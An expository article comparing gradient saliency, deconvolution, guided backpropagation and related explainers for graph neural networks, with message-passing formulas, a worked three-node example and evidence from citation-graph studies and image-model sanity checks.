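# Gradient saliency, deconvolution and GNNExplainer compared as explainers of graph neural networks

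## Graph neural networks and importance scores

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). In a citation network, for example, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. Each node also has a list of numbers, its features. In node classification, the model predicts a node's class from its features and those of the nodes around it. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, tested this on citation networks, using class labels for only a small share of the papers and having the model predict the rest.

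Because a graph neural network mixes the features of many nodes, its output alone does not show which neighbours, edges or features produced a given prediction. A post-hoc explainer tries to recover that information without changing the trained model. For a single prediction, it gives each node, edge or feature a number called an importance score. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the prediction with respect to every input. Deconvolution alters the backward calculation that produces these derivatives. GNNExplainer learns a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply parts of the input.

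Much of the direct evidence on these methods comes from industry. Researchers at the telecommunications company Ericsson wrote two of the main studies. A third, *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026), comes from Sapienza University of Rome and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. It argues that nobody can deploy an unexplained model where laws such as the EU AI Act require transparency.

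### Message passing

Most graph neural networks share one computational scheme. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit it. The model works in rounds, or layers. In each round a node v collects a message from every neighbour w, adds the messages up, and uses the total to update its own state:

$$h_v' = U(h_v, m_v), \qquad \text{where } m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw})$$

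Here $h_v$ is the state of node v before the round, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's features, and $h_v'$ is its state afterwards. $m_v$ is the total of the messages, $N(v)$ is the set of v's neighbours, and $e_{vw}$ holds any features of the edge. Training fits the functions M and U, which can differ from round to round. In node classification, a node's class scores come from its state after the last round.

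The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is a simple instance. For all nodes at once, one layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2} \tilde A \tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

The matrix $H^{(l)}$ has one row of numbers per node, and $W^{(l)}$ holds the trainable weights. $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, plus a 1 on the diagonal for every node. $\tilde D$ holds the row sums of $\tilde A$. The function σ is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The same layer is easier to read for a single node, as in PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.nn.conv.GCNConv*, a documentation page of a Python library for graph networks:

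$$x_i' = \Theta^\top \sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat d_j \hat d_i}}\, x_j$$

with $\hat d_i$ equal to one plus the number of i's neighbours, when all edges have weight 1. A message therefore counts for less when either end has many links. The degrees fix these factors before training starts, and no feature value can alter them.

Attention layers drop that restriction. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, introduced the graph attention network (GAT), in which the layer learns how much weight each neighbour gets. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, then found a defect in it and proposed a second version, GATv2, which the Ericsson studies use. The two versions differ in the score they compute for a message from j to i:

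$$\text{GAT: } e(h_i,h_j) = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(a^\top [W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\right)$$

$$\text{GATv2: } e(h_i,h_j) = a^\top \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(W [h_i \,\|\, h_j]\right)$$

The bars join two lists end to end, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them. In the first version, the score increases with two separate terms, one for the receiver and one for the sender. The receiver's term is the same for all its neighbours, so every node in the graph ranks possible senders in the same order. GATv2 removes this limit by moving the vector a outside the LeakyReLU. On a small lookup puzzle that Brody and colleagues built, a GAT with one set of attention weights could not fit even its training data, while GATv2 reached 100 per cent on both training and test data.

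The complete GATv2 layer, as PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gatv2_conv* implements it, uses one matrix for the receiver and another for the sender:

$$x_i' = \sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \alpha_{ij}\, \Theta_t x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(a^\top \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\Theta_s x_i + \Theta_t x_j)\right)}{\sum_{k \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \exp\left(a^\top \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\Theta_s x_i + \Theta_t x_k)\right)}$$

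Every attention weight depends on the receiving node's own state $x_i$, so changing that node's features can alter the prediction by shifting weight between neighbours, as well as through the message the node sends itself. Changing one neighbour's features can also affect the others, because the weights sum to one and a rise in that neighbour's weight lowers their combined weight. An explainer for a GCN layer does not have to account for these effects.

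### Self-loops and the computation graph

Both node-by-node formulas sum over the neighbours of node i and over i itself. The term for i comes from a self-loop, an edge from a node to itself, which lets the layer keep the node's own features. Without it, a single GCN layer would compute a node's new state only from its neighbours. PyTorch Geometric adds self-loops to both kinds of layer by default, but users can switch them off.

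A graph neural network with self-loops can often classify a node without its neighbours. In *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer models with self-loops on three citation graphs, then removed every neighbour of each test node. The GCN still predicted the original class for 73 per cent of nodes on Cora, 76 per cent on CiteSeer and 81 per cent on PubMed. GATv2 did so for 59 per cent on Cora and 70 per cent on CiteSeer. For most nodes, the neighbours can shift the model's confidence but do not decide the class, which limits what a neighbour's importance score can mean. Without self-loops, the neighbours matter far more, but gradients fail to detect some of them.

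Each layer carries information one step along the edges, so a model with k layers draws on nodes up to k steps away. *GNNExplainer*, the 2019 paper that introduced the method of that name, calls this region the node's computation graph and points out that the computation graph and its features fully determine the prediction, so an explainer can ignore the rest of the graph. In a two-layer model, the computation graph contains the node's neighbours and their neighbours. The node's own features also return to it, because the first layer passes them to its neighbours and the second passes them back as part of the neighbours' messages.

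### What an explainer returns

Some models have an explanation built in. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) calls these models self-interpretable and notes that building in the explanation often reduces accuracy. Post-hoc methods instead explain a finished model with fixed weights. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) separates model-level methods, which describe a model's general behaviour, from instance-level methods, which explain one input. Gradient saliency, deconvolution and GNNExplainer are all instance-level methods that produce a new set of scores for each prediction.

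Nerini and colleagues write the output of such a method as a matrix with a row per node and a column per feature, and a list with one number per edge. For the Cora graph, the full matrix would hold about 3.9 million numbers, nearly all of them irrelevant to any one prediction because they belong to nodes outside the computation graph. The remaining rows are still too long to read, since every document in Cora has 1,433 features, so a user who wants to know which neighbours mattered needs one score per node.

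There are several ways to combine a node's feature scores into one importance score, and they can rank nodes differently. Suppose the feature scores of one neighbour are 0.9, 0 and 0, and those of another are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The largest value and the sum of squares (0.81 against 0.48) both rank the first neighbour higher, but the mean ranks the second higher (0.4 against 0.3). Image saliency originally used the largest value, which suited pixels with three colour channels, and a later adaptation to graphs used the sum of squares, or squared norm. Llorente and colleagues average the absolute values instead, because the norm over-represents a few features with large gradients. They leave a thorough search for the best rule to others. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes another rule, which sets negative gradients to zero and sums the rest. Under that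 rule, a neighbour whose gradients are all negative scores zero, however strongly it counts against the predicted class.

GNNExplainer can avoid having to combine several scores per node, because its mask can hold a single number for each node. Edge scores also have to be converted to node scores. For PGExplainer, a related method, Llorente and colleagues assign each edge's score to the node that sends the message.

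Importance here means importance to the model. If two networks trained on the same graph rely on different neighbours, their correct explanations differ. A score that looks odd to an expert may therefore accurately describe a model that behaves oddly.

### The citation graphs

Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are common datasets in the literature on node classification. Each node is a document, each edge is a citation link, and a node's class is the document's subject. The features are a bag of words, which records the words a document contains but not their order.

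| Graph | Documents | Citation links | Stored edges | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 10,556 | 1,433 | 7 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 9,104 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 88,648 | 500 | 3 |

Kipf and Welling report the number of links. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.datasets.Planetoid* stores about twice as many edges because it keeps each link in both directions. Dividing the stored edges by the number of documents gives an average of 3.9 neighbours in Cora, 2.7 in CiteSeer and 4.5 in PubMed, so a ranking of direct neighbours is usually short. Training uses only 20 labelled documents per class, or 140 in Cora and 60 in PubMed.

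Both Ericsson studies use these three graphs, and their networks have two GCN or two GATv2 layers with a ReLU between them. Nerini and colleagues also use two-layer networks, but they use only Cora from this group, along with a GitHub graph, a modified film-rating graph and two synthetic ones.

### A three-node network

In a much smaller network, every explainer's arithmetic fits on a page. The target node t has two neighbours, a and b, which are not linked to each other. Each node has one feature, with $x_t = 1$, $x_a = 2$ and $x_b = -2$. In the first layer, each node adds its own feature to its neighbours' features to get a sum s, then computes two hidden units, ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s). In the second layer, t sums 2·ReLU(s) − 3·ReLU(−s) over t, a and b. A positive output means class one.

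| Node | s | ReLU(s) | ReLU(−s) | 2·ReLU(s) − 3·ReLU(−s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| a | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| b | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

The output is 2 + 6 − 3 = 5, so the network puts t in class one. Only the first hidden unit is active at t and a, and only the second is active at b. The feature of t enters all three sums, because t has a self-loop and is a neighbour of both a and b. The feature of a enters the sums of t and a, and the feature of b enters the sums of t and b.

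This model is a two-layer GCN with first-layer weights 1 and −1 and second-layer weights 2 and −3, but without GCN's degree factors, to keep the arithmetic short. With those factors, t's own feature would be multiplied by 1/3 in its sum and each neighbour's by about 0.41, and the output would be about 0.65, still class one.

Whether a or b matters more to the output of 5 depends on how importance is defined, and the three explainers define it differently. Computing time matters in choosing among them, because each prediction needs its own explanation. *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Llorente, Boal and colleagues, 2026) explains that naive batching fails because, when two target nodes share a neighbour, their separate scores for it merge into one. A fast explanation is of little use unless it is faithful, meaning that its scores reflect what the model uses.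 Researchers usually check this with a deletion test, removing inputs in the order of their scores and recording how the prediction changes.

Comparing the explainers raises three questions. The first is whether they agree, because if they rank the neighbours alike, the quickest is sufficient. The second is stability, meaning whether one explainer gives the same scores when run twice on the same model and input. The third is how much the scores depend on the architecture, GCN or GAT. *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) reports that GNNExplainer's feature scores varied substantially with the random seed and the architecture, even though the models classified every graph correctly.

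## Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency scores an input by how fast the predicted class score changes when that input changes slightly. The method comes from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The size of a pixel's weight then shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates its score for class c:

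$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its entry in w. One backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training, computes every entry. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score instead of the softmax probability, because the probability of a class also rises when the scores of other classes fall.

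Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to locate objects in photographs. Their entry in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest had an error of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. The winner, unlike their entry, was trained on object positions. The maps evidently carry information about where the object is. This does not show that the maps are faithful, since a network may also rely on the background. Llorente and colleagues point out that even this kind of visual check is impossible for graphs.

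### One score per node

In a graph, the inputs are the features of the nodes. Llorente and colleagues define the saliency of node i for a target node k as

$$M_k(X_i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j} \left| \frac{\partial y_{kc}}{\partial X_{ij}} \right|$$

where $X_{ij}$ is feature j of node i, N is the number of features, and $y_{kc}$ is the target's score for its predicted class c. Nodes outside the computation graph score zero.

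Two papers from 2019 had already brought saliency to graphs, with other ways of reducing the gradient to one number. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, used the squared norm. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, set negative entries to zero and took the norm of the rest, in order to keep only the inputs that contribute positively to the class. Here are the three rules for two neighbours with two features each:

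| Gradient of the class score | Mean absolute value | Squared norm | Norm of the positive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour p: 1 and −5 | 3 | 26 | 1 |
| Neighbour q: 3 and 2 | 2.5 | 13 | 3.6 |

Neighbour p comes first under the first two rules and last under the third, which discards the −5.

Taking absolute values or squares of the gradient discards its sign. Baldassarre and Azizpour trained a network on a made-up epidemic, in which sick people infect their contacts unless the link is virtual or the contact is immune. For an immune person, the gradient on the "immune" feature was negative because the model would have predicted infection without immunity. They found the sign useful enough to plot the signed gradients instead of the squared norm. For a person who became infected, the gradient was large on that person's own features, since someone sicker at the start would also be sicker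 at the end, whereas a human would have named the sick contact as the cause.

### The three-node network, path by path

A node's feature can reach the output along several paths. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) expresses the gradient as a sum over all paths from the input node to the target, where each path contributes the product of the derivatives along its steps.

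In the three-node network, every path runs through one of the sums s at t, a or b. Where s is positive, as at t and a, raising it by 1 raises the output by 2. At b the sum is negative, so raising it by 1 lowers ReLU(−s) by 1, and the weight of −3 turns this into a rise of 3 in the output. Adding up the paths gives the gradients:

| Feature | Path through t's sum | Path through a's sum | Path through b's sum | Gradient |
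|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | none | 4 |
| b | 2 | none | 3 | 5 |
| t | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Because each node has one feature, these are also the saliency scores. The target scores highest because its feature has three paths to the output. Node b ranks above a, the other neighbour.

### Gradient×input

Saliency gives b a higher score than a, but does not show that the two affect the output in opposite directions. The signed gradient does not show this either, because it is positive for both nodes and only their features differ in sign, 2 for a and −2 for b. Gradient×input multiplies the signed gradient by the feature value, so the scores are 4 × 2 = 8 for a, 5 × (−2) = −10 for b and 7 × 1 = 7 for t.

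These three numbers add up to 5, the network's output. As long as the same hidden units stay active, the network is a plain linear function:

$$2(x_t + x_a + x_b) + 2(x_a + x_t) + 3(x_b + x_t) = 7x_t + 4x_a + 5x_b$$

The coefficients are the gradients. No constant is left over because the network has no bias terms, which are the constants that most layers add to their sums. If the last layer added a bias of 1, the output would be 6, but the scores would still add up to 5.

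Multiplying the gradient by the input also matters for the citation graphs. A document contains only a small part of Cora's 1,433-word vocabulary, so most of the gradients in a node's saliency score are for words the document lacks and describe the effect of adding them. Gradient×input sets those terms to zero. This may be one reason why Nerini and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.94 for its feature scores in node classification and 0.61 for saliency's, on a scale where a random ranking gets about 0.5.

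### Small changes and removals

A gradient gives the effect of a small change in a feature, but users often want to know what the model would have predicted without a given neighbour. Kakkad and colleagues similarly object in their survey that sensitivity is not an accurate measure of importance. The gradient and the effect of removing a neighbour can be compared directly in the three-node network.

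| Neighbour | Saliency | Gradient×input | Output without the neighbour | Loss from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 8 | −6 | 11 |
| b | 5 | −10 | 12 | −7 |

Removing a lowers the output by 11 and flips the predicted class. Removing b raises the output by 7 and leaves the class unchanged. Removing a has the larger effect, although saliency ranks b first.

Gradient×input gets the signs right but not the sizes, for two reasons. Setting a's feature to zero moves the sum at t from 1 to −1, and below zero the slope is 3 instead of 2, so the output falls by 9 instead of 8. Removing node a also cuts the path on which t's own feature travels to a and back, which contributed another 2 to the output.

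### Edge saliency

Citation links have no features, and without a number attached to an edge there is nothing to differentiate. Baldassarre and Azizpour noted that an explainer for images, applied to such a graph, would miss the links entirely. The usual solution is to give each edge an artificial weight that multiplies the message crossing it. With a weight of 1 the network's output does not change, but the weight now has a gradient. He, Rafiey and colleagues define the edge score as

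$$\mathrm{GRAD}_v(i,j) = \left.\frac{\partial\, \Phi(v;G)}{\partial\, \omega_{ij}}\right|_{\omega_{ij}=1}$$

where $\Phi(v;G)$ is the network's output for node v in graph G and $\omega_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from i to j. Edge saliency is the absolute value of this number. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.captum* does the same thing in practice: it creates a list of ones, one per edge, and tracks their gradients.

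In the three-node network, the edge from a to t carries two messages. In the first layer it brings a's feature, 2, into t's sum, where the slope is 2. In the second layer it brings a's finished contribution of 6 to the output. The gradient is therefore 2 × 2 + 6 = 10. For the edge from b to t it is 2 × (−2) − 3 = −7. Deleting the edge from a lowers the output by 11, and deleting the edge from b raises it by 7, so the edge gradients are much closer to the effect of removal than the node gradients were. Edge saliency ranks a above b, the reverse of node saliency. The edge weight scales everything the neighbour sends, including t's own feature when it returns through the neighbour, while the node gradient covers only the neighbour's feature.

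He, Rafiey and colleagues proved that the match is exact for linear networks if each layer has its own copy of the edge weight. The scores of one layer's edges add up to the output, and each score equals the drop in output from deleting that edge in that layer. The result does not hold when all layers share a single weight per edge, because one path can use the same edge twice, as when t's feature passes through t's self-loop in both layers. It also does not hold with ReLUs. The values 10 and 11 above differ because the sum at t changes sign.

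In trained networks with up to five layers, they also lowered each edge weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and counted the edges whose gradient changed sign. In node classification only a small percentage did, slightly more in the more nonlinear networks. In graph classification, where one prediction covers a whole graph, almost all did. So for the node-level task considered here, the sign of an edge's gradient is usually a good guide to whether deleting the edge would raise or lower the score.

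### Saturation and noise

A gradient can be zero for an input that matters. For example, a ReLU network can compute min(x, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the gradient is 0 because the output has reached its maximum, yet setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Explainability researchers call this saturation. He, Rafiey and colleagues describe the same problem for inactive ReLUs: the gradient is zero along any path through one, so it does not show what an edge would do if the path were active. In networks without self-loops, this can happen to direct neighbours of the target.

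Integrated gradients is the standard remedy. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral input x′, the baseline, to the actual input x, and multiplies the average by the difference between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x_j') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

In the example with the ceiling, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the drop in output when x is set to 0. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline.

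On a graph, someone has to choose the baseline. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues used a graph with the same nodes and edges, all of an "unspecified" type. The model should be undecided about such a graph, so they added examples with random labels to its training data. This isn't possible for anyone who has to explain a finished model.

For the three-node network, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same result as gradient×input. Shrinking all the features by the same factor does not change the sign of any sum, so the gradient stays constant along the line from the baseline to the input. Bias terms and attention weights break this equality in larger models, but the difference can still be small in practice. In Nerini and colleagues' node-classification tests, both methods had an average faithfulness of 0.94 for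 features, while for edges integrated gradients scored 0.87 and gradient×input 0.86.

The other common complaint is noise. Pope and colleagues call gradient maps noisy and say they may need smoothing. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off. If the feature of b were −3.1 instead of −2, the sum at t would turn negative and the three gradients would change from 4, 5 and 7 to 5, 6 and 8.

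SmoothGrad adds random noise to the features many times and averages the resulting gradients. Llorente and colleagues take the absolute value only after averaging, so gradients that change sign between copies cancel. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues apply SmoothGrad to gradient×input, with 100 noisy copies and a noise variance of 0.15. Neither version helps much where the gradient is already steady. In the three-node network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 would almost never switch a unit, and the scores would stay at 4, 5 and 7. SmoothGrad does not fix saturation either, because noise that small around x = 2 never brings the ceiling model below 1. In Llorente and colleagues' tests on GCNs, SmoothGrad and plain saliency gave almost the same results.

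### Gradients through attention weights

*DEGREE* (2023), a paper on a rival explainer, treats a GCN layer as an attention layer with fixed weights. A GAT's weights depend on the features, so its gradient has a second part. For a neighbour k of node i in a single GATv2 layer, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial x_i'}{\partial x_k} = \alpha_{ik}\, \Theta_t + \alpha_{ik} \left(\Theta_t x_k - x_i'\right) \left(\frac{\partial e_{ik}}{\partial x_k}\right)^\top$$

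where $e_{ik}$ is the attention score before the softmax. The first term is the message part: the neighbour's feature changes, and the layer passes on the fraction $\alpha_{ik}$ of the change. The second is the attention part: the feature changes the neighbour's score, which moves weight towards or away from it. The size of that part depends on how far the neighbour's message $\Theta_t x_k$ lies from the weighted average $x_i'$. If all neighbours send the same message, shifting weight between them has no effect.

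Along the message part, attention weights multiply from layer to layer. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a two-layer GAT in which one edge appears twice among the paths to the target. Its weight is 0.25 in the second layer and 0.9 in the first, but the first-layer message must still pass through the target's self-loop, which has a weight of 0.25. The edge's total is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, while averaging its two weights gives 0.575.

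The attention part also stops gradient×input from adding up to the output. Suppose a node averages two neighbours with features 1 and −1, and each neighbour's attention score is 0.55 times its feature. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The gradients are 0.96 and 0.04, so gradient×input gives 0.96 and −0.04, which add up to 0.91 before rounding instead of 0.5. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the general form of this surplus for the related attention layers in Transformers. The surplus depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the inputs, which is rarely zero because the scores depend on the inputs.

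Their remedy is to treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. In the example, this restores scores of 0.75 and −0.25, which add up to 0.5. The method outperformed existing explainers in most of their tests, which included Transformers for graphs. However, its explanations leave out how the receiving node's features affect its attention weights. The saliency formula of Llorente and colleagues uses the full gradient, so for GATv2 it combines the two parts in one score.

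Edge gradients have a related limitation. Setting an edge's weight to 0 removes its message but leaves the other attention weights unchanged, whereas deleting the edge makes the softmax redistribute its attention weight among the remaining edges. In the example, removing the second neighbour's message gives an output of 0.75, and deleting its edge gives 1. The effect is milder in a GCN, where deleting an edge changes the degree factors of the remaining messages.

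## Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are variants of gradient saliency. Like saliency, both send a signal backwards from the class score to the input features, but they change how it passes through each ReLU. They come from research on image classifiers, where they give much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, built the DeconvNet to find out which patterns in an image excite a given unit deep inside a network. They kept that unit's activity, set the other activities in its layer to zero, and worked back to the pixels layer by layer. At each layer the DeconvNet first reverses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, by putting values back at the positions ("switches") of the maxima recorded during the forward pass. It then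 passes the signal through a ReLU, because forward activities are never negative and their reconstructions should not be either. Finally it applies the layer's filters, transposed. The resulting pictures showed, for example, that one unit responded to the grass in the background of several photographs and not to the objects in front. To check the pictures, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image with a grey square, and a unit's activity dropped sharply when the square hid the region that the DeconvNet had picked out.

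Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution differs from ordinary backpropagation only in the ReLU step. Both use transposed filters, and the switches route the signal back through max-pooling layers in the same way as the gradient.

### Three rules at a ReLU

Let y be the number that enters a ReLU in the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches the ReLU in the backward pass. The three methods differ in T, the signal that continues towards the input:

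$$T_{\text{plain}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[y>0], \qquad T_{\text{deconv}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[R>0], \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[y>0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R>0]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. There are four possible cases:

| Unit in the forward pass | Signal R | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | positive | R | R | R |
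| active | negative | R | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | positive | 0 | R | 0 |
| inactive | negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They had trained an image classifier without max-pooling, so the DeconvNet had no switches to use, and it no longer produced recognisable pictures for the higher layers. They argued that many different patterns can excite a unit in a high layer, so a reconstruction needs information about the particular image, which the switches would otherwise provide. Adding the forward condition y > 0 supplied this information and made the pictures sharp again.

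Springenberg and colleagues point out that neither method computes a true gradient. In a linear model, which has no ReLUs, both give the same result as saliency.

### The three-node network again

In the three-node network, the backward signal at each hidden unit is its second-layer weight, which is 2 for ReLU(s) units and −3 for ReLU(−s) units. At t and a, ReLU(s) is active and its signal is positive, so all three rules pass the signal. ReLU(−s) is inactive there and its signal is negative, so all three rules block it.

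At b the sum is −1, and the three rules give different slopes. The plain gradient passes through the active ReLU(−s) unit, where the signal of −3 is multiplied by the first-layer weight of −1 to give a slope of 3. Deconvolution blocks this path because the signal is negative, but lets the signal through the inactive ReLU(s) unit, which gives a slope of 2. Guided backpropagation blocks both paths, so its slope is 0.

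| Rule | Slope at t's sum | Slope at a's sum | Slope at b's sum | Score of a | Score of b | Score of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Deconvolution | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The score of a does not change, because a's feature never passes through b's sum. The score of b falls from 5 to either 4, which ties it with a, or 2, which puts it behind a.

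According to Kakkad and colleagues, both methods clip negative signals to keep only the inputs that push the output up. Clipping does not always do this. In the example, raising b's sum by 1 raises the output by 3, but guided backpropagation removes that path because the signal is negative at the ReLU and turns positive only at the next weight. The altered gradients also no longer account for the output. Multiplied by the feature values, the plain gradients added up to 5, the network's output, while the deconvolution scores add up to 6 and the guided scores to 8.

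### One ReLU in a graph network

Baldassarre and Azizpour applied guided backpropagation to graphs in 2019. Llorente and colleagues adapted the DeconvNet in their 2023 study and wrote that nobody had done so before. Their only change was to average the absolute values over a node's features, as they did for saliency.

Little of the original DeconvNet remains when it is applied to graph neural networks. Transposed filters become transposed weight matrices, and the signal travels back along the edges with the same degree factors or attention weights as in the forward pass. A node classifier of this kind has no max-pooling to reverse, which leaves the ReLU rule, and a two-layer network applies that rule only once, between the layers. In their 2026 paper on parallel computation, Llorente and colleagues describe this design as typical of classification networks.

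For a two-layer GCN the deconvolution score can be worked out in full. Write $\hat A_{ji}$ for the degree factor on the message from i to j, $W_{fh}$ for the first-layer weight from feature f to hidden unit h, and $V_{hc}$ for the second-layer weight from h to class c. The signal that reaches unit h at node j, when k is the target, is $\hat A_{kj} V_{hc}$. Degree factors are never negative, so the sign of the signal depends only on $V_{hc}$, and deconvolution blocks the same hidden units at every node. The altered gradient for feature f of node i is then

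$$\left(\sum_j \hat A_{kj} \hat A_{ji}\right) \left(\sum_h \max(V_{hc}, 0)\, W_{fh}\right)$$

The left-hand factor is the total weight of the two-step paths from i to the target, and it depends only on the links. The right-hand factor is the same for every node. Deconvolution therefore ranks the neighbours by path weight alone, whatever their words or the trained weights, unless the right-hand factor is zero for every feature. The three-node network has no degree factors, so path weight is the number of paths, which is two each for a and b and three for t. Multiplying by 2 gives the scores of 4, 4 and 6.

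With degree factors, deconvolution favours neighbours that have few links. If the target has two neighbours that are not linked to each other, one with a single link and one with nine, their path weights are about 0.34 and 0.08. The document with a single link therefore scores more than four times as high, whatever either document contains.

The plain gradient does not split up in this way because it depends on whether unit h is active at node j, which in turn depends on the features of j and its neighbours. If the same hidden units are active at every node in the computation graph, saliency and guided backpropagation also rank nodes by path weight, and all three methods agree exactly.

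### Attention layers

The derivation fails in a GATv2 network because the signal reaching a hidden unit has an attention part as well as a message part, and the attention part can be positive at one node and negative at another. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation clip the sum of the two parts. If the message part is 2 and the attention part is −3, the sum is −1, so both rules block the whole signal, including the positive message part.

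The rules do not change the derivatives of the LeakyReLU and softmax in the attention calculation. In the first layer, this calculation lies between the ReLU and the input features, so negative signals that arise there reach the features unclipped. In this respect a GATv2 network resembles a GCN with one ReLU, even though its layers contain more nonlinear steps.

### Doubts from image models

Two studies from 2018 cast doubt on guided backpropagation for images, one by experiment and the other mainly by theory.

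In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that an explanation of a trained model should change if the model does. In their parameter-randomisation test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the new explanations with the originals. They tested an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. The plain gradient changed, but guided backpropagation did not, however many layers they randomised. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. They did not describe testing the DeconvNet.

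In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels to more than 95 per cent accuracy on those labels, which forces a network to memorise them. The guided backpropagation pictures changed but still marked most of the digit as relevant. Gradient×input also kept the visible shape of the input, especially where most input values were zero. The bag-of-words features of the citation graphs are mostly zero too, so a plausible-looking list of words from gradient×input is weak evidence that the method reflects the model.

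Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) developed the theory in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They first observed that, on a trained network, changing the class being explained greatly changed the saliency maps but left the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation pictures almost the same. They then analysed a small network with random weights, made up of one layer of filters, one ReLU and an output layer. With enough filters, guided backpropagation on this network approximately returns the input image, whichever class is being explained.

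With random filters and no max-pooling, guided backpropagation recovers the input, while the plain gradient and deconvolution return noise. Suppose a patch of two pixels has values (1, 1) and the filters are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Only the first two respond to the patch. Clipping leaves only positive backward signals, which over many random filters average to the same value for every filter direction. Guided backpropagation therefore adds up the active filters and gets a multiple of the patch. The plain gradient keeps the random signs of the signals, so its sum is noise. Deconvolution ignores which filters were active and adds all four, which cancel. With max-pooling, deconvolution behaves much like guided backpropagation, because the switches send the signal almost only to active units.

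In a graph network without max-pooling, the theory suggests that deconvolution's output does not depend on the particular input. The formula for the two-layer GCN confirms this, since it contains no feature values. It is more doubtful whether guided backpropagation would recover the input on a graph. The number of filters required for Nie and colleagues' guarantee grows with the number of inputs to each filter. For filters with 27 inputs, they estimate that it is no more than the order of a thousand. A hidden unit in a GCN for Cora has 1,433 inputs, about fifty times as many, so the same guarantee would require tens of thousands of hidden units.

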